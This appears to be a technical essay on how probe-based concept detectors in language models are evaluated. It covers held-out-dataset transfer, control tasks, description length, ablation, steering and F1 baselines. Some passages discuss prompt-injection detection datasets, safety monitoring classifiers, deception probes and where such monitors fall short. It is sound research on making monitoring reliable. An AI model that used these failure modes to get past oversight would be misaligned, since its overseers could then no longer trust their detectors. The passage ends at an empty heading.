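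The weighting schemes probably failed for a simpler reason. However much weight the Mosscap prompts get, a probe can't learn from them that the same system prompt may precede a harmless question. Learning that would require new examples, in which ordinary users ask the password-keeping chatbot about the weather.

### When probes transfer well

Some detectors lose little on new data. The Llama probe was 96.7% accurate on SafeGuard when that dataset was held out, and the false alarm rate was at most 2% on Dolly and OpenOrca, two held-out collections of ordinary instructions. The high-stakes probes, trained on texts written by GPT-4o, also did well on six outside collections.

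A probe does better on a held-out dataset when similar datasets remain in the training data. Dolly and OpenOrca resemble each other, and a search for duplicates found that 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. Holding out a dataset doesn't eliminate this leak, contrary to what Fomin writes, because the copy in the other dataset is still in the training data. The attack datasets show the same dependence. The probe's accuracy across the two datasets of plainly harmful requests was 71.1% with one of them held out and 44.6% with both held out.

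It also helps if the training data includes both positive and negative examples in the same format as the new data. Enron consists of ordinary business emails. When it was left out of training, most of the remaining emails contained attacks, and the false alarm rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. If the training data had included many harmless emails from another company, the probe might have done much better.

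The datasets also have to use the same definition of the concept. GPT-4o labelled all six high-stakes collections by one definition, whereas "malicious" in Fomin's collection covers everything from asking for a bomb recipe to tricking a chatbot into revealing a password. A probe that has learned to recognise dangerous topics may not flag a riddle about a password. Some of the drop may therefore come from a change of concept, which avoiding shortcuts would not prevent.

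The choice of layer can matter far more on new data than on the original benchmark. Held-out accuracy on SafeGuard stayed between 96.4% and 97.3% at every layer and token position that Fomin tried on Llama. On BIPIA, accuracy was 63.1% at the last layer, 14.2% at layer 25 and 7.4% at layer 19.

### A held-out-dataset test, step by step

Suppose a team has a sarcasm detector and five collections of text: tweets, forum comments, product reviews, headlines and film dialogue. Each has 1,000 texts, half of them sarcastic.

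1. Write down what counts as sarcasm. Have two people label 100 texts from each collection without seeing the original labels, and repair or drop any collection whose labels they often dispute.
2. Remove exact and near copies across all the collections. If two collections come from the same website or the same language model, treat them as one.
3. Within each collection, try to predict the label from length, word counts and author or publisher. A high score is a warning that the collection contains a shortcut.
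4. Hold out one collection and set aside 500 of its texts for testing. Choose the layer, extraction technique, aggregation rule and threshold on the other four collections, leaving out each of them in turn. Then train on all four and score the test texts once.
5. Train a comparison detector on the same number of texts, replacing 500 of them with the unused half of the held-out collection. Score it on the same 500 test texts, so that the only difference is whether training included this source.
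6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every collection and report each result.

These are invented results:

| Held-out collection | AUROC, source in training | AUROC, source held out | Accuracy at the original threshold | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Forum comments | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Product reviews | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
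| Headlines | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Film dialogue | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

On product reviews, the detector still ranks texts well, but its threshold is wrong. A few dozen labelled reviews would be enough to set a better one. The last column gives the accuracy at the best threshold, which was chosen using the test labels, so it is an upper limit and shouldn't count as the detector's accuracy.

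On headlines, the detector fails to rank sarcastic examples above the others, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Headlines also have the highest AUROC when their source is in the training data. Both results could occur if all the sarcastic headlines came from one satirical website, because a detector could learn the website's style. Step 3 should have caught this, because the publisher would predict the label perfectly.

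The average AUROC on held-out collections is 0.84. If the five collections are a fair sample of the texts the team cares about, the 95% interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.95. The team would need more collections to narrow it, since more tweets from the same five would hardly help.

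## Does accurate detection show that the model uses the concept?

Accurate detection shows that a concept can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In several recent studies, a probe detected a concept almost perfectly, yet pushing the activations along the matching vector barely changed the output or changed it in the opposite direction from the one intended.

### From "readable" to "used"

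Suppose a linear probe on a language model detects sarcasm with an AUROC of 0.95. Someone who concludes that the model represents and uses sarcasm relies on four further claims:

- The activations make sarcasm easy to read. This is false if the probe did most of the work itself, for example by memorising which words tend to be sarcastic.
- The model learned this in training. This is false if an untrained network of the same design would do as well.
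- The probe's vector represents sarcasm. This is false if the vector mixes sarcasm with something that often accompanies it, such as politics.
- Later layers use sarcasm to produce the output. This is false if they ignore it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. They then trained the same kind of probe on the random tags and calculated

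$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, hidden layer of 10 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network memorised random tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

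Detectors of whole texts need a different control. If every text gets its own random label, nothing learned from the training texts helps with the test texts, and the control AUROC is always about 0.5. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs in the test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, which depends partly on where in the reasoning the state occurs. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC exceeded this control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B, so the probes used information beyond position.

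High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, interprets it that way. If most sarcastic texts in the data are about politics, a probe that detects politics instead of sarcasm will also do much better on the real labels than on random ones.

Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets labels from the model through a prompt. The method reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the paper. Another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion, so the paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Activations usually identify the word, which helps with any task that gives each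 word a fixed label.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both train a probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far. The total number of bits is

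$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block }b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(c_j\mid z_j)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks, and $q_b(c_j\mid z_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label $c_j$ of activation $z_j$.

Encoding a yes-or-no label takes 1 bit before the probe has learned anything and 0.15 bits once the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. For 1,000 labels, the total is about 237 bits if the probe learns the task after 100 examples and about 576 bits if it needs 500, even though the finished probes are equally good.

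On ELMo's word vectors, before the model adds any context, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would have been negative. The random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, however, compared with 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these vectors, and accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length doesn't solve the problem of shortcuts, though, because an easy shortcut also gives a short description.

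### The text already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. A model computes its activations $Z$ from the text $S$, so they cannot hold more information about a concept $C$ than the text does:

$$I(C;Z)\le I(C;S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If no two texts produce the same activations, the two sides are equal. We would then learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. They also ask why a measure should penalise memorisation, since memorisation is part of knowing a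 language.

One study compared activations from the language model BERT with word vectors that ignore context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages. In theory, it can't provide less than the word vectors, but its estimate was lower in some languages because real probes learn from limited data.

That gap between theory and practice is also the best reply to the objection. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease. Description length is one definition, since it measures how many bits are needed to encode the labels with a given kind of probe. The objection doesn't invalidate probing, but it limits what a probe can show. A good score supports the claim that sarcasm is easy for this probe to read from the activations, but later layers may not read them in the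 same way.

### Untrained networks

Voita and Titov also randomised all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors. Part-of-speech probes reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained model's first layer and 95.7% on the randomised model's, compared with 91.3% on the word vectors alone. Random layers mix in some context, which explains more than half of the apparent gain from training. Description length separated the two networks more clearly, at 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the randomised one.

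The same control has exposed weak measures of sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders fitted to untrained networks often get interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders fitted to trained networks. In *SAEBench* (2025), linear probes were much less accurate on an untrained network than on a trained one, as they should be, but the untrained network scored higher on one measure of how switching off autoencoder features affects probes.

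*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained language model and instead freezes parts of the autoencoder at random values. In 21 of 30 comparisons, probes that use one feature did significantly better with fully trained autoencoders. The other nine comparisons may have been too small to detect a difference, because each autoencoder had only three training runs.

### Probes that use more than the concept

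Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use unrelated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof applies to classifiers that maximise the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if the data is separable and training continues long enough.

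Suppose activations consist of two numbers, one for "dog" and one for "grass". Photographs with dogs are at (1, 0.5) or (3, −1), and photographs without dogs are at (−1, −0.5) or (−3, 1). The dog number alone classifies every photograph correctly, with a margin of 1. The vector (2, 1), scaled to length 1, has a margin of 1.12, so training that maximizes the margin selects it, and the probe also responds to grass.

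This also causes trouble for ablation, which removes a vector from the activations to test whether the model needs it. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's vector with length 1, ablation changes each activation $z$ to

$$z' = z-(z\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

In the example, (3, −1) becomes (1, −2). Some of the dog signal remains, and the grass signal has doubled. If the model's output then changes, the change in the grass signal may be the reason. Kumar and colleagues therefore reject amnesic probing, in which researchers treat a drop in accuracy after such a removal as evidence that the model used the concept. Repeating the removal doesn't fix the problem, because it can eventually destroy everything in the activations.

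Sadeghi and Becker mention a later method, from 2023, that calculates and removes the whole subspace that linear classifiers use to detect a concept. This solves the problem of incomplete removal, at least for linear probes. But if dogs and grass occur together in the data, preventing a probe from detecting dogs still changes the information about grass.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied how the way a probe is trained affects its vector. For a probe that predicts a number, the weight on each principal component of the activations is

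$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny chance covariance.

In one experiment, researchers fitted probes for people's birth years to Llama-2-7B's activations. To test a probe's vector, they replaced one person's value along it with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved toward the second person's. With the unpenalised probe's vector, the typical error was 3.7 decades, the same as with no replacement. A penalised probe's vector reduced the error to 2.7 decades, close to the 2.5 for a vector trained directly on such swaps.

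The unpenalised probe predicted birth years best, but Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored it on the same 8,000 people, so some of that accuracy comes from overfitting. The result was similar in a small artificial network, where overfitting can't be the explanation because the data contained every possible input. So a probe can come close to a vector that affects the output. However, the group chose the penalty by measuring the effect of the swaps, so they needed the causal test to find the right probe.

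### Comparisons with random vectors

Any two sets of examples yield a vector, so a causal effect needs a comparison with meaningless vectors. In TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, each of the repeated training runs gives one score, for example for the effect of "striped" on the zebra output. A meaningless vector would score 0.5 on average. The significance test is therefore a t-test of whether the average score $\bar{q}$ over $m$ runs differs from 0.5:

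$$t=\frac{\bar{q}-0.5}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. With 500 runs and $s = 0.1$, an average of 0.52 gives a $t$ of 4.5, which is highly significant even though the effect is tiny. The runs also share the same pictures of striped things, so they are not fully independent. A reader should look at the average score as well as the p-value.

For ablation, random vectors are a fair control only if the activations vary as much along them as along the probe's vector. Otherwise, removing the probe's vector may do more damage just because it changes the activations more. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares each probe vector with 200 random ones along which the activations' variance is within 20% of that along the probe's vector. In every case tested, removing the probe's vector lowered the model's accuracy more than removing any of the random ones. Goldberg and colleagues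 used a looser version of this control when they compared their attention-head ablations with random removal orders.

Even so, the ablation did not erase the target from the activations. Models often carry the same information along several directions, so if an ablation has no effect, the model may be using another direction. Researchers should train a new probe on the altered activations before concluding that the model doesn't need the concept.

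### Detection and steering

Steering means adding a concept vector to the activations to bring the concept into the output. AxBench steered toward the same 500 concepts per layer that it used for detection. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean.

| Technique | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
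|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

A response that gets a 0 on any rating scores 0 overall, and every other response scores at least 1. The probe averaged 0.098, so at most about 10% of the responses steered with it scored above 0 on all three ratings. PCA, the worst detector in the table, steered about as well. Using labels to choose an SAE feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

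In *PoolBench*, Agarwal measured how much steering changed the share of a model's words that expressed a concept. For most aggregation strategies, the average change was within 0.05 of zero. The strategy with the second-highest detection score had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, on Llama and Gemma.

Such results could mean that the model uses the concept but responds to a different vector from the one that detects it best, or that a probe can detect the concept even though the model doesn't use it.

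On AxBench, the first explanation fits better. ReFT-r1 steered toward the same concepts at the same layers, so later layers respond to those concepts, and the probe had the wrong vector. Agarwal attributes the weak steering in *PoolBench* to a fundamental limit of the representations, but the experiment can't establish that. It used logistic regression for detection and difference in means for steering, so a different steering vector might have worked.

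The earlier example of a concept that raises two numbers by 2 each, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, shows why the vectors differ. The best probe puts 25 times as much weight on the first number, because the second is noisy. But to imitate what the concept does to the activation, a push has to raise both. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of vectors

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_P-\mu_N)$$

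where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a vector suited to detection, and a very large one gives the difference in means.

They compared vectors at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. AxBench doesn't control for this. It scales each vector's steering strength by the vector's highest concept score, which may have given the probe a lower strength. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the vectors that were best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that were best for detection. For truthfulness, the best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 but only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For positive sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference in means, so the gap between detection and steering varies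 between concepts.

Steering with the difference in means can also fail. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma-2-2B about 50 invented places and things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly, but adding the difference in means made the model invent more answers. A vector built from the model's output weights for cautious opening words instead reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. For output format, a single vector both detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code marks and stopped it from doing so. None of 100 random vectors stopped it.

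In other cases, the model seems not to use information that a probe can read. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe detects whether a statement is true without error. But adding the probe's vector to the model's activations at four strengths, up to about 9% of a typical activation's length, did not consistently change how often the model answered truthfully.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares 24 families of concepts and finds that steering works best where a concept aligns with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token. Steering toward a continent raised the probability of the intended answer by up to 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts such as whether a number is odd or even, the increase was usually below 0.01.

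In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a model to keep a word secret. Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even while the model answered unrelated questions. Bersia and Gaintseva interpret this as a lasting trace of the training, not as a sign that the model was using the word. The probes may also have learned to recognise each copy of the model, since the probes' training and test data included examples from the same copies.

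### What feeds a probe

Palit and colleagues tested whether the parts of a model that produce a probe's score also determine the model's next token. They traced which sparse features contributed to the score and which to the token, then removed features and measured the effects. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
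|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those that feed only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those that feed only the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those that feed both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the probe's score can fall by more than half without changing the model's next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that detecting a concept and producing output rely on separable mechanisms. The separation is partly built into their test, because they put any feature that the tracing linked to both the probe's score and the next token in a separate group. Removing that group changed the next token in 38% of cases for toxicity and 67% for truthfulness, so the model may well use some of what the probe reads. A single token is also a narrow measure of use, since a model that has detected an insult might still begin its reply with "The" and only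 later refuse to repeat it.

### Which claims need these controls

| Claim | Evidence needed besides accurate detection |
|---|---|
| The detector works on a company's traffic | Tests on new data at the threshold in use |
| One layer makes the concept easier to read than another | Selectivity or description length at both layers |
| The model learned the concept in training | The same probe on an untrained network |
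| The vector represents the concept and not something that accompanies it | Test data in which the two occur separately |
| The model uses the concept | Ablation or steering that beats matched random vectors |

A monitoring classifier needs only the evidence in the first row. The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues contain small neural networks, so they might do poorly on a control task. A poor score there doesn't matter if the probes catch cyberattack requests and rarely flag harmless ones. A monitoring classifier can also rely on a trace that the model doesn't use. Later training could remove that trace, so the company should test the classifier again after each update.

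The other controls are needed when someone uses the filter's output to draw conclusions about the model. A deception probe may be good enough to select conversations for human review, but claiming that the model knew its answer was false also requires causal evidence. So does planning to make the model honest by adding or removing the probe's vector.

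## When is a gain in F1 a real improvement?

A gain in F1 is a real improvement if it would also appear with other texts and concepts, and if it prevents enough errors to matter for the detector's purpose. F1 alone can't show either, because it also depends on the threshold and how common the concept is. Goldberg and colleagues report a gain of up to 14 F1 points for the maximum token score. This gain is fairly well supported, although 14 points is the largest of six gains. Agarwal reports a gain of 0.016 in AUROC for the winning aggregation strategy in *PoolBench*, which is much less well supported.

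### The score of a detector that always says yes

A detector that says yes to every text finds all the positives, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of texts that contain the concept, which is the base rate $p$. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot p\cdot 1}{p+1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A detector that labels every text positive has an F1 of 0.67 when 50% of the texts contain the concept, 0.18 when 10% do and 0.02 when 1% do. On a balanced test set, an F1 of 0.60 is therefore worse than labeling every text positive, but it is very good if only 1% of the texts contain the concept.

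Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when a detector's scores carry no information, labeling every example positive gives the highest expected F1, whatever the base rate. Its F1 is therefore the right baseline for any detector with a threshold tuned for F1. Random guessing gives a lower baseline. For the photographs in COCO, Goldberg and colleagues reported, in an earlier version of their paper, an F1 of 0.32 for labeling everything positive and 0.26 for random guessing.

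The base rate also changes the F1 of a useful detector. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives, and we run it on 10,000 texts.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the concept | 5,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 4,500 | 90 |
| False positives | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
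| F1 of always saying yes | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The detector separates the two groups equally well in both columns, so its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, is the same. F1 falls because there are now more than five false alarms for every true positive.

A reader who knows a detector's recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ can calculate its F1 at any base rate:

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+pr+(1-p)f}$$

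If a paper reports only F1, a company whose data has a different base rate can't calculate what F1 to expect.

### Choosing the threshold

Part of the drop from 0.92 to 0.26 is avoidable, because a threshold that suits balanced data is far too lenient for a rare concept. If the scores for positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal spread, the highest F1 this detector can reach at the 1% base rate is 0.61, using a stricter threshold that finds 57% of the positives and flags 0.3% of the negatives.

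In the comparison with prompting, labeling one more text as positive raised F1 whenever its probability of containing the concept was above half the current F1. Lipton and colleagues proved that the best threshold is likewise half the highest F1 that any threshold can achieve. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning, for instance, that 30% of the texts given a probability of 0.3 contain the concept. In the example, a text exactly at the best threshold has a probability of about 0.3 of containing the concept, which is about half the F1 of 0.61.

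A more general version of the rule covers raw concept scores, which are not probabilities. The detector should classify examples with a given score as positive if the ratio of positives to negatives among them is at least the best achievable intersection over union, which equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, or 0.44 in the example.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold that maximizes it can't exceed a probability of 0.5. That is too low if false alarms are worse than missed positives. If one false alarm is as bad as ten missed positives, the detector should flag the concept only when its probability is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

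The rule also makes the decision on one text depend on the other texts in the test set. A text with a probability of 0.4 counts as a positive if the best F1 is 0.6, which puts the threshold at 0.3, but not if the best F1 is 0.9, which puts it at 0.45. A threshold tuned for F1 on an easy dataset may therefore be too strict for a harder one, even if the probabilities are accurate on both.

Lipton and colleagues assigned 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles, choosing a threshold for each heading to maximise the average F1. Several very rare headings, including "Platypus", were then assigned to more than a third of the test articles. The classifier had no useful information about these headings, so assigning them often was the best way to raise their F1, which for "Platypus" was still below 0.0005. The problem didn't show in the average F1 because other headings scored well.

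Tuning can also go wrong in the opposite direction when positives are scarce. Suppose a useless detector scores 1,000 validation texts, ten of which contain the concept. Flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.02. But at least one positive has roughly a 10% chance of landing among the ten highest scores, and flagging only those ten then gives an F1 of at least 0.10. Tuning would pick that threshold, and its advantage would disappear on new texts. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse. Their analysis implies that, at a base rate of 1%, a single positive text that ranks first by chance can mislead the choice of threshold unless there are about 10,000 validation texts.

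### When another metric is better

F1 suits a detector that will run at the tested threshold, on data with about the same base rate as the test set, when misses and false alarms are about equally harmful. Lipton and colleagues point out that precision and recall reported separately are more informative than F1 alone. Two other metrics are often more useful for rare concepts.

Average precision measures how well a probe keeps negatives out of the top of its ranking. We sort the texts from highest score to lowest, compute the share of positives among all texts up to and including each positive, and average these shares. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives roughly the base rate, so the baseline for this metric also changes with the share of positives in the dataset.

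Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of positives that score above a threshold chosen so that, say, 1% of negatives exceed it. It suits a filter with a known limit on false alarms.

To see how much the metric can matter, suppose ten of 1,000 texts contain the concept. Detector A ranks nine positives first and the tenth below 200 negatives. Detector B ranks 20 negatives first, then all ten positives.

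| | AUROC | Average precision | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |
| Detector B | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0% | 100% |

Both detectors put 200 of the 9,900 pairs in the wrong order, so their AUROCs are identical. A person who can check only ten texts a day would find nine positives with A and none with B. Someone who can tolerate 20 false alarms but must not miss a positive should choose B.

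Measuring recall at a very low false positive rate requires many negative examples. With 200 negatives, a rate of 1% allows only two texts above the threshold, so one unusual text can change the result considerably.

### Testing the metrics themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics with two sanity checks. The metrics measure how well a description such as "pets" matches the inputs that activate a given unit, which can be a neuron, a sparse autoencoder feature or a linear probe. This task differs slightly from concept detection, but it also compares activations with concept labels, so the results apply to detectors as well.

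The missing labels and extra labels tests both start with a description that fits the unit. The first removes half of the concept's positive labels at random, as if the description had been too narrow. The second adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if it had been too broad. A sensible metric should give a lower score in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues pass a metric if its score falls for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests, which cover vision models, language models and simulated ideal units.

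They treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their recall is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, which is a detector's precision. Their precision is a detector's recall, and their "inverse" AUC and AUPRC correspond to a detector's AUROC and average precision. The table uses the detector's terms and shows how often each metric fell on real units.

| Metric for a detector | Labels removed | Labels added |
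|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation of activations and labels | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

F1, intersection over union and correlation pass. Average precision is borderline because it also fails for simulated units that are active on exactly half of the inputs. AUROC and accuracy fail mainly because they handle rare concepts poorly.

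If a dog detector also responds to cats, its AUROC can be high even though its F1 is much lower. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts mention dogs, another 100 mention cats, and the detector gives all 200 the same high score and every other text a lower score. Its AUROC for dogs is 0.995, because the cat texts are only about 1% of the negatives. With a threshold that flags those 200 texts, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

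AUROC is still a reasonable way to compare two rankings of the same texts, and its independence from the base rate is useful when datasets differ. The sanity checks are also only a minimum requirement. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts and measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81 and AUROC 0.76. Average precision scored only 0.69, although it had done well on the sanity checks with real units. F1 therefore looks like a reasonable default, though it measures a detector's performance at only one threshold.

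### How averaging can change the winner

Most papers average F1 over many concepts, and the weight given to each concept can affect which method scores higher. Suppose two detectors are both tested on people, who appear in 500 of 1,000 photographs, and umbrellas, which appear in 20.

| | F1, person | F1, umbrella | Equal weights | Weights by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
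| Detector B | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Always yes | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

B scores higher when all concepts have equal weight, and A scores higher when concepts are weighted by frequency. Someone who wants to tag a photograph collection with few errors may prefer A. Equal weights are better for judging whether a method works for concepts in general.

Weighting concepts equally in an average F1 has the less obvious effect of favoring gains on rare concepts, which can raise the average much more because they start from a lower score. Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with two concepts at base rates of 50% and 10%. Always predicting "yes" gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for an average of 0.42. Perfect detection of the common concept would raise the average to 0.59, and perfect detection of the rare one would raise it to about 0.83.

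Goldberg and colleagues weight concepts by frequency, so the floors for their averages are higher than they would be with equal weights.

### The 14-point gain

The 14 points come from detectors that use Llama's activations and linear separators. The table compares the maximum token score with the strongest alternative on each of the six main datasets.

| Dataset | Always yes | Strongest rival | Rival's F1 | Maximum's F1 | Gain in points |
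|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.32 | Prompting | 0.686 | 0.827 | 14.1 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.34 | Mean token score | 0.514 | 0.567 | 5.3 |
| Pascal | 0.38 | Mean token score | 0.709 | 0.823 | 11.4 |
| PERSUADE | About 0.38 | Averaged activations | 0.551 | 0.639 | 8.8 |
| El Capitan | About 0.40 | Averaged activations | 0.580 | 0.696 | 11.6 |
| GoEmotions | 0.10 | Averaged activations | 0.348 | 0.449 | 10.1 |

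The average gain is 10.2 points, so "about 10 points, ranging from 5 to 14" describes these results better than "up to 14". The largest of several estimates also tends to be too high. If the true gain were 10 points on all six datasets and each estimate had a standard error of 2 points, the largest estimate would be about 12.5 points on average.

The floors for COCO, OpenSurfaces, Pascal and GoEmotions come from the earlier version of the paper, and those for PERSUADE and El Capitan are estimates. Tuning can always set a detector's threshold so low that it labels nearly every example positive, so the weakest tuned detector on a dataset should score close to the floor. On the four datasets with known floors, its score was within 0.03 of the floor.

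The gains rank differently relative to the floors. On COCO, the rival is 37 points above the floor and the maximum is 51 points above it, an increase of 38%. On El Capitan, the gain in F1 is smaller, but the margin above the floor grows from about 18 points to about 30, or by nearly two thirds. On OpenSurfaces, both methods are fairly close to the floor, at 17 and 23 points above it. The maximum is better there, but neither method detects materials dependably.

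The gain also depends on how good the rivals are, so a larger gain can accompany a worse detector. Across all 48 combinations of dataset, model and vector type, the gain averages about 9 points, ranges from −1.4 to 17.4, and is below 5 in 13 of them. It is largest for Qwen on GoEmotions with k-means centroids, where the maximum reaches an F1 of 0.448 and the best rival reaches 0.274. With linear separators the maximum does slightly better, at 0.466, but the gain shrinks to 12.3 points because the rival improves more.

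The 14 points on COCO may also be too generous, because prompting had no tuned threshold.

### From F1 points to errors

F1 points are hard to interpret, but a few assumptions turn them into errors. If $T$ is the number of true positives, the total number of misses and false alarms is

$$E = 2T\,\frac{1-F_1}{F_1}$$

If precision and recall are equal, this simplifies to $2C(1-F_1)$, where $C$ is the number of inputs that contain the concept.

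If COCO's average floor of 0.316 described a single concept, that concept would appear in 18.8% of photographs, or 188 in 1,000. With equal precision and recall, prompting would make 118 errors per 1,000 photographs and the maximum token score would make 65. The 14-point gain in F1 would therefore prevent 53 errors per 1,000 photographs, which most users would notice.

The estimated reduction in errors depends heavily on the assumption that precision and recall are equal. If prompting had a recall of 0.55 and the maximum a recall of 0.95, the maximum would make only about 20 fewer errors at the same F1 scores. If prompting had a recall of 0.95 and the maximum 0.73, it would make about 106 fewer. Reporting precision and recall for both methods would remove this uncertainty.

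Equal gains in F1 can prevent very different numbers of errors on different datasets. By the same method, the 10.1-point gain on GoEmotions corresponds to about 11 fewer errors per 1,000 comments, because each emotion is rare, while the 5.3-point gain on OpenSurfaces corresponds to about 22 fewer per 1,000 images. The rare errors may still be the more important ones. For example, missing one request for help with a cyberattack can matter more than mislabelling 20 photographs of wood.

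### How much of a gain could be chance

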